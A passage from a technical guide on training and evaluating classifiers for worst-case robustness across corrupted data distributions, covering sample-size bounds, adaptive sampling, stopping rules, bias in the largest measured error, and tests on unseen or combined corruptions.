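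Peng reached nearly the same bound at the same time with a different method. The plain method takes about 1/ε² rounds with (d + k)/ε² new examples each, or (d + k)/ε⁴ in total. Running it first at the coarser accuracy √ε confines the losses to a range of about 2√ε, so only about 1/ε rounds are then needed and the total falls to (d + k)/ε³. Repeating this step brings the exponent of 1/ε ever closer to 2, but the computation grows exponentially.

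Either method produces a randomised model. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues prove that returning a single classifier from the original class can require about dk/ε² examples, which can eliminate the whole saving. This lower bound doesn't cover an ensemble that averages predictions, because the ensemble may lie outside the class.

With known corruptions, the designer can avoid most of this, because applying every corruption to n clean images gives n examples from each of the k distributions. Estimating every classifier's error on all the distributions then takes only about (d + ln k)/ε² clean images, a bound obtained by adding up the probabilities that each of the k estimates fails. In the example with 40 distributions, this is about 401,500 images. This approach needs no adaptive sampling and produces a single model. Multi-distribution learning is more useful when the data come from different cameras,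 hospitals or languages and each needs its own labels.

None of these formulas is useful for choosing the size of a neural network's training set. A network's VC dimension, d, is typically at least of the order of its number of parameters. The digit network has 814,000 parameters, so d/ε² at ε = 0.05 is about 326 million images. Yet networks generalise well from the standard MNIST training set of 60,000 images, of which Chen and colleagues used 55,000.

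### How often the sampling has to adapt

Collecting data in many small rounds is inconvenient if each round needs a new recording session or team of labellers. The algorithm of Zhang, Zhan and colleagues takes about ln k/ε² rounds, or roughly 1,500 for 40 distributions at ε = 0.05. In November 2025, *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* reduced this to about √k, or six to seven rounds for 40 distributions, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The total number of examples stays at about (d + k)/ε².

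Each time the new algorithm samples, it collects enough data to support weights several times higher than any so far. It then keeps updating the model and the weights on the stored data, and samples again only when the weights leave the range that data can support.

If some model makes no errors on any distribution, even fewer rounds help. Three rounds reduce the total number of examples to about d√k/ε, compared with dk/ε for a single round. With k = 100, d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the total falls from 10 million to 1 million. About ln k rounds reduce it to (d + k)/ε, or 110,000.

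An example adapted from the paper's lower-bound proof shows how the rounds save data. Suppose that learning one of 100 distributions takes 1,000 examples, ten others take 100 each, and the remaining 89 take ten each, but nobody knows which are which. The first round draws ten examples from every distribution, which is enough to learn the 89 easy ones. The second draws 100 from each of the other eleven, and the third draws 1,000 from the one that remains. The total is 3,100 examples, whereas a single round would have to draw 1,000 from every distribution, or 100,000.

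It remains open whether far fewer than √k rounds are enough when no perfect model exists. Most existing methods use their data only to train on weighted mixtures and to measure losses. The paper proves that if ε is at most about 1/k, such methods need a number of rounds that grows as a power of k, unless they collect far more data.

### Regularisation, stopping and new data in practice

Before changing the objective, a designer should compare the training and validation losses for each corruption. If every training loss is close to zero but the validation losses differ, the designer should try stronger regularisation first. For image networks, the results of Sagawa and colleagues suggest trying penalties of 0.01 to 1 instead of the usual 0.0001. Strong penalties also required a lower learning rate, which they cut from 0.001 to 0.00001 on Waterbirds. For a pretrained language model, it is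 better to start with early stopping. The designer should run the same search for the uniform-mixture baseline.

The stopping rule should use the worst-case loss on validation data, checked at least once per pass. Idrissi and colleagues got their best group DRO models after about 15 of 60 passes on CelebA and 6 of 360 on Waterbirds, and longer training reduced performance on the worst group. Choosing models by average validation accuracy instead lowered group DRO's worst-group accuracy by 14.9 points. Yang and colleagues found a similar effect without group labels. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy left worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below its value at the best possible stopping point, while stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy left it only 1.8 points below.

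Validating on each corruption separately needs no extra labelling, since the designer knows which corruption each image has undergone. The validation images must be made from clean originals that are not in the training set. Otherwise the network may have memorised the digit itself, which can't be detected by adding new noise to the same image. The validation set must also be large enough that no corruption looks worst just by chance.

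Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case *precision*, the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. For a medical test, this could mean more false alarms, so a designer should check precision as well as accuracy before choosing the final model.

The same losses show where more data would help. If a corruption has a high training loss, new examples are unlikely to lower it, and the remedy is a larger network, a different weighting or less severe corruption. If its training loss is low but its validation loss is high, the model needs more examples. By the C/√n rule, adding 168 waterbirds on land to the existing 56 would halve that group's gap, while adding 168 images to the largest group would shrink its gap by about 2%. When the distributions are corrupted copies of one dataset, new clean images are the most useful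 addition, because each one gives a new example of every corruption.

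## Testing the trained model, including on corruptions it never saw

The designer stops training and tunes the model to get the lowest worst-case validation loss, so that loss can't also serve as the final result. The final test needs clean images that played no part in those choices, each corrupted in every listed way. Few lists of corruptions are complete, so a second test should use corruptions that aren't on the list.

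### What to report

The results should include the loss and error rate on each component distribution for both the minimax model and the uniform-mixture baseline, followed by the worst-case and average loss. Someone who expects 60% clean and 40% noisy images can then calculate the expected loss for that mixture. If training subtracted floors or targets from the losses, the results should include those values too.

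Drops from clean accuracy can mislead when reported alone. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models that answer questions about images, using 19 corruptions at five strengths. Qwen2.5-VL had the largest drop, from 66.7% to 55.2%, but was still the most accurate of the 13 on corrupted images. Falcon2 had the smallest drop, 4.0 points, and ended at 40.1%. The net drop also doesn't show how many answers changed. Across all models, corruption turned 12.0% of answers from right to wrong and 4.8% from wrong to right. The test used questions chosen for their sensitivity to corruption, so the changes would probably be smaller on typical questions.

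The baseline should get the same compute and model selection as the minimax run. The fairest measure of compute is the number of images each run processes, since the number per step can differ. If the minimax run saves 100 models and keeps the one with the lowest worst-case validation loss, the baseline should save 100 and choose the same way. Both should get the same number of tuning runs, and repeating each several times with different random starts shows how much of the difference between them is luck.

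How to test the result also depends on whether it is one model, an ensemble or a randomised model. An ensemble of 50 networks should be compared with a baseline ensemble of the same size, which the digit experiment by Chen and colleagues did not include. For a randomised model, the results should also give the worst-case loss of each stored model, for users who draw one model at random and keep it.

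### Why the largest measured error is too high

Suppose a model has a true error of 10% on each of ten corruptions, and the designer measures each error on its own 200 test images. The standard error of each measurement is √(0.1 · 0.9/200), or 2.12 percentage points. Some measurements come out too high and others too low, and the maximum picks out the highest. The largest of ten independent normal values lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above their mean, so the expected largest measured error is

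10% + 1.54 · 2.12% ≈ 13.3%

The cause is the same as for the largest batch loss during training. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common measures of performance differences between groups have the same upward bias. Slides in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) warn that the exaggerated differences can lead people to adjust a model unnecessarily and make it worse for everyone.

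The bias is largest when the true errors are equal. This puts minimax models at a disadvantage, because minimax training tends to equalise the highest losses. A baseline with a true error of 8% on nine corruptions and 13% on the tenth has a true worst-case error three points higher than the model above. But its expected largest measured error is also about 13.3%, because the measured errors on the other nine corruptions rarely exceed that on the tenth. With 200 images per corruption, the test would on average show no advantage for the minimax model.

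If every corruption is applied to the same clean images, the measured errors tend to rise and fall together, because an image that is hard to read when noisy is often hard to read when shrunken. If every pair of measurements has correlation ρ, the bias in the maximum is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5, the expected maximum falls from 13.3% to 12.3%. If the model misreads exactly the same images under every corruption, the bias disappears, but each measurement still has a standard error of 2.12 points, and all ten are off by the same amount.

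### Larger test sets, separate selection and confidence limits

The simplest remedy is to use more test images. With 2,000 per corruption, the expected maximum in the first example falls to 11.0%, and with 10,000 it falls to 10.5%.

The designer can also use one set of images to find the worst corruption and another to measure the error on it. With 200 images per corruption in each set, the expected result is 10% for the minimax model. It is about 12% for the baseline, because the designer correctly picks the 13% corruption only about four times in five. This method can't overestimate the worst-case error on average, but it underestimates it whenever the designer picks the wrong corruption. If the corruptions share clean images, all versions of an image must go into the same set.

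An upper confidence limit for the worst-case error needs no correction for the number of corruptions. The designer computes an ordinary one-sided 95% limit for each corruption and takes the highest. The limit for the truly worst corruption has a 95% chance of being above that corruption's true error, and the highest limit is at least as high. If the largest measured error is 13.3% on 200 images, its limit is about 17.2%.

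A lower limit for the worst-case error, or a claim about which corruption is worst, needs simultaneous intervals, which all hold together with a probability of 95%. The simplest method divides the permitted 5% chance of failure by the number of corruptions, so each of ten one-sided limits lies 2.58 standard errors from the measurement instead of 1.64. For the same 13.3%, this gives a lower limit of about 7.1%, so the result is compatible with a true error of 10% on every corruption. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) points out that using one fixed margin for all groups makes the intervals uselessly wide when some groups are small. Corrupted copies of a test set are all the same size, which avoids this problem.

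*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) compares two models using the *bootstrap*, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the test data. The study drew 1,000 resamples, found the worst group in each, and measured the difference from a model trained on the pooled data in the ordinary way. With corrupted images, each draw should take a clean image together with all its corrupted versions. The bootstrap shows how uncertain the difference is, but it doesn't remove the bias of the maximum, because each resample adds new noise to the noise already in the test set.

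*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) shows when the upward bias in the largest measured drop matters. It reports each model's largest drop in accuracy over 133 combinations of corruption and strength. On MMBench, a test of visual perception (869 questions used), the largest drop was 26 to 34 points for every model, far more than chance would produce. On MMMU-Pro, a test of expert reasoning (532 questions), two models had a largest drop of only 5.6 points. Suppose each corruption is harmless on average but makes 10% of answers wrong and corrects another 10%. The standard error of each drop is then about 1.9 points, and the largest of 133 independent drops would be around five points by chance. The actual settings share their questions and aren't independent, so the bias should be smaller, but 5.6 points is still weak evidence of a real failure.

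### What the training guarantee leaves out

The training guarantee covers only mixtures of the listed distributions, which leaves out images that are both shrunken and noisy. A model can handle each corruption perfectly and still fail on their combination. Suppose a network recognises a 7 whenever its score for 7 is above zero. A clean 7 scores 1.0, and shrinking and noise each subtract 0.6. Either corruption alone leaves a score of 0.4, so the network makes no errors on any of the three datasets. Both together lower the score to −0.2, so the network misreads the digit.

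In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) trained networks on clean images and six individual corruptions, including blur, noise, inverted colours and a quarter-turn, then tested them only on 160 combinations of two to six corruptions. The images were handwritten characters, small photographs and faces. Encouraging the network to represent an image in the same way under every corruption improved results on the combinations only marginally. A network with a separate module to undo each corruption did better, but the experimenters chose the right modules for each test image. In practice, someone would first have to identify which corruptions are present.

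A combination of corruptions can do less harm than the worst single corruption. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) corrupted several kinds of input at once, for instance by dropping words from the text and adding noise to the images. Gemini 3 Flash did better under each of the 29 combinations than under the worst single corruption, a severe loss of words. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus did better under 26 of the combinations and at most 1.09 points worse under the other three. This may not hold for two corruptions of one image, because they damage the same evidence, whereas a model can sometimes use an image to make up for damaged text.

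A listed corruption is also new to the model if it is stronger or weaker than the versions used in training. For example, a mixture of full-size digits and digits shrunk by 25% contains no digit shrunk by 10%. Performance can drop suddenly as strength increases. In *SwordBench* (2026), the accuracy of the image model CLIP began to fall visibly at the third of five levels of Gaussian noise, but only at the fourth level of shot noise, which imitates the grain of a photograph taken in poor light. The benchmark leaves out the fifth level because it often obscures the object. Tests of stronger corruptions should likewise stop where people can no longer give the correct answer.

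How bad an image looks is a poor guide to which corruptions need testing. Saxena and colleagues found that mild glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, lowered accuracy on MMBench by 8.1 points, while strongly reducing brightness lowered it by 1.6 points.

### Training on some corruptions and testing on others

Mixtures, combinations and changes in strength all involve corruptions the model has already seen. To test it on unseen ones, researchers train on some corruptions and test on others. The studies of digits and photographs below mostly used ordinary training with equal or random shares of each corruption. They therefore show how training on corrupted images transfers, but not what the minimax objective adds.

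The benchmark closest to the digit example is MNIST-C, which consists of 15 corruptions that Mu and Gilmer (2019) selected from a pool of 31. They first trained a small convolutional network on clean digits. In one experiment, for each of the 31 corruptions, they trained the network further on the other 30 and tested it on the one left out. In another, they trained it on all 31. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

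| Tested on | Clean training only | All corruptions except this one | All 31 corruptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation | 56.3 | 87.4 | 96.9 |
| Edge outlines only | 67.2 | 74.0 | 95.7 |
| Fog | 91.7 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Scaling | 96.0 | 85.4 | 97.5 |
| Inverted stripe | 91.5 | 75.4 | 98.2 |
| Mean of the 15 | 90.7 | 92.2 | 97.5 |

Training on 30 other corruptions raised mean accuracy by only 1.5 points. The whole gain came from translation, and mean accuracy over the other 14 corruptions fell by 0.6 points. Accuracy fell by 10.6 points on scaling and by 16.1 on the inverted stripe. The lowest accuracy rose from 56.3% to 74.0%, but training on all 31 corruptions gave 95.7%. Including a corruption in training therefore helped far more than training on many others.

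*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) reports a more severe failure in ResNet-50 networks trained to sort photographs into 16 categories, where guessing is right 6.25% of the time. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than chance on uniform noise, although the two look alike to people. Networks trained on eight kinds of image, with one of the two noises left out, were highly accurate on all eight but only 11% to 14% accurate on the missing noise. A network trained on that noise exceeded 70%.

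Training on some corruptions transfers well to others the model never saw. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, showed that carefully tuned training with Gaussian and speckle noise easily matched the best earlier results on ImageNet-C. That benchmark, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), applies 15 corruptions at five strengths to photographs, and its rules exclude the corrupted images from training. The noise training also worked on MNIST-C. But *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) found that training with Gaussian noise significantly lowered accuracy under severe fog and low contrast.

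Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, offer an explanation that fits most of these results. Training on altered images helps against a test corruption if at least a few of the alterations resemble it. To measure resemblance, they compared the average change each alteration causes in a trained network's internal features with the average change the corruption causes. They defined the distance between a training scheme and a corruption as the distance from the corruption to the closest alteration in a large random sample from the scheme. Across 512 training schemes for small photographs, a smaller distance went with a lower error for most corruptions, and the rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15.

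They then built a test on which existing methods had no such advantage. They created 30 new corruptions, kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, and adjusted their strength so that an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 had about the same error on both sets, 58.1% and 57.7%. The table shows how much each training method lowered these errors, in percentage points.

| Training method | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
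| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoAugment (learned mixes of common edits) | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix (random chains of edits, blended) | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Adversarially learned noise | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment (images altered by a distorted network) | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but AugMix keeps 60% of its gain on the dissimilar corruptions, while Patch Gaussian keeps only about an eighth. Results also vary a lot among the dissimilar corruptions. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error by 31 points on one and by about two on another, so even the average over these corruptions is a poor predictor of the error on another unknown corruption.

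### Results for current models

Older benchmarks are less informative for models trained on web images, because a good score may only mean that the model has seen similar corruptions before. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found images with blur, noise, fog and compression like those of ImageNet-C in LAION, a large collection of web images used for training. They designed six artificial distortions that are rare on the web, such as rebuilding a picture from small tiles of other pictures, and tested 58 models on 16 categories. The best models matched or beat the best human observers, but a large vision transformer with 99.8% accuracy on undistorted photographs reached only 24.6% when stickers covered parts of the image. After training on these same six distortions, it reached 67.4% on the sticker images, and its lowest accuracy across the six rose by the same amount. Its accuracy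 on undistorted photographs fell by only 0.6 points.

Larger models aren't always more accurate in the worst case. When Saxena and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL models on MMBench, worst-case accuracy (clean accuracy minus the largest drop) was 62.1% for the model with 4 billion parameters, 60.0% for the 8-billion version and 61.3% for the 30-billion version. The larger models were more accurate on clean images but had larger worst-case drops. Some of the drops came from operations that a system might perform by accident, such as enlarging an image. Flipping an image upside down also lowered accuracy severely, but a flip can change the correct answer to a question about position, and in those cases it isn't a corruption in the sense used here.

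*GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open models on questions about videos with twelve types of artificial corruption. Accuracy on corrupted videos rose from 56.0% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model (0.8 billion parameters) to 80.3% for the largest (27 billion). Most of this gain reflects general ability, since accuracy on clean videos rose by 21.8 points and the drop caused by corruption shrank only from 10.4 to 7.9 points.

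They also tested models on 572 real driving videos filmed at night or in rain, snow or fog. MiniCPM-V 4.5 was more accurate than Cosmos-Reason2-8B under all four simulated versions of these conditions but less accurate under all four real ones. A designer who chooses between models by their results on simulated rain may therefore pick the wrong one. Current proprietary models also make errors in such weather. GPT-6 Luna, for example, answered 84.7% of the questions correctly in rain and 79.8% in snow. These videos have no clean versions to compare against, so some of the errors may have other causes than the weather.

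Training on artificial corruptions still raised the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model's accuracy on videos of real weather from 76.7% to 81.1%, or about 75 more correct answers out of 1,716. Some of this gain may come from practice with the type of question rather than with poor visibility.

### When the list is incomplete

Broad random augmentation has the best direct evidence among the ways to prepare for unlisted corruptions. Mintun and colleagues found that methods combining many different edits kept more of their gain on unfamiliar corruptions than methods based on noise alone. They also found that adding a few edits similar to the test corruptions helped much more than adding many dissimilar ones hurt. A designer can therefore apply random edits to every listed dataset and keep the minimax objective over the listed corruptions. The edits must preserve the correct answer, which rules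 out large rotations for digits, and the uniform-mixture baseline must get the same edits.

Starting from a large pretrained model is sensible when one is available and fast enough, because its training data probably included most common corruptions. The list is still needed, as the sticker result shows. Pretraining also makes the final test harder to interpret, since few corruptions are certain to be absent from that data.

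The designer can also enlarge the set of distributions, most directly by combining corruptions, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Six corruptions, each used at most once, give 30 ordered pairs and 1,950 ordered combinations of two or more. The order matters because shrinking smooths only the noise added before it. A practical approach is to add the most plausible pairs as separate component losses and draw longer combinations at random.

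Rusak and colleagues enlarged the set in another way, with an opponent that learns whichever noise distribution harms the classifier most. This adversarially learned noise, listed in the table above, improved on their tuned Gaussian noise. It kept 41% of its gain on dissimilar corruptions, less than AugMix did, because the opponent could choose only among kinds of noise. Adversarial training on individual images can do worse still. On MNIST-C, three adversarially trained networks had mean accuracies of 79% to 81%, compared with 91.2% for ordinary training. Under increased brightness, one of them fell to 10.4%, about chance level.

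For some simpler models, the worst-case guarantee covers more than mixtures of the training distributions. Fries, Reichstein and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-case low-rank approximations*, study principal component analysis, which summarises data by the few directions in which they vary most. Its loss depends on the data only through the covariance matrix, so the guarantee covers any distribution whose covariance is a weighted average of those in training, even if the distribution isn't a mixture. They trained on five regions and tested on others, using measurements of carbon, water and energy exchanged between ecosystems and the atmosphere. Across 20 choices of regions, worst-case training improved the worst region's explained variance by a median of 25.6% in training regions and 16.6% in new ones, relative to pooled training. It lowered average performance in the training regions by a median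 of 7.5%. This is encouraging evidence that a worst-case gain can carry over to distributions not used in training, but the guarantee doesn't extend in this way for neural networks, because their loss depends on much more than the covariance.

### A leave-one-corruption-out test

A designer can estimate how well training transfers to unseen corruptions by repeating it with each listed corruption left out in turn, as Mu and Gilmer did, and can run this test for both objectives.

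1. Group similar corruptions, and always leave out a whole group. *BIRD* (2025) trains on 15 corruptions and tests on four others, but the four include Gaussian blur and speckle noise, while the 15 include four other blurs and three other noises. Success on such a test says little about an unfamiliar corruption.
2. For each group, train one model with the minimax objective and one on the uniform mixture, using only the remaining corruptions. Choose the settings and the stopping time without looking at the group left out.
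3. Test both models on that group. Compare them with a model trained only on clean images and with models trained on the full list.
4. Report the accuracy for every group left out, along with the lowest. In Mu and Gilmer's results, training without translation achieved 77% of the gain available from including it, and training without edge outlines achieved 24%. This percentage becomes meaningless when the available gain is small, so the report should also give the accuracies themselves.
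5. Test the models trained on the full list on pairs of corruptions in both orders, and on each corruption at a higher strength than in training.

When the three groups are digits with a background pattern, shrunken digits and noisy digits, step 2 takes six training runs. With more groups, the designer can save time by training one network on clean images and continuing training from it for each group, as long as both objectives start from the same network.

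If the minimax model does better than the baseline on the listed corruptions but worse on the groups left out, it may have specialised in the list, and broader augmentation is the first thing to try. If both models do badly on a left-out group, that kind of corruption has to stay on the list, and other equally distinct corruptions may need to be added. Accuracy in use could still fall below the lowest accuracy in these tests, because a new corruption may be less like the listed ones than they are like each other.

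Once these results have influenced the list or the augmentation, the same corruptions can't provide an unbiased final test. Mintun and colleagues recommend dividing the corruptions into validation and test sets, with dissimilar ones in each. The designer should therefore set aside a few unusual corruptions and any available real corrupted images at the start, and use them only once, on the finished model.
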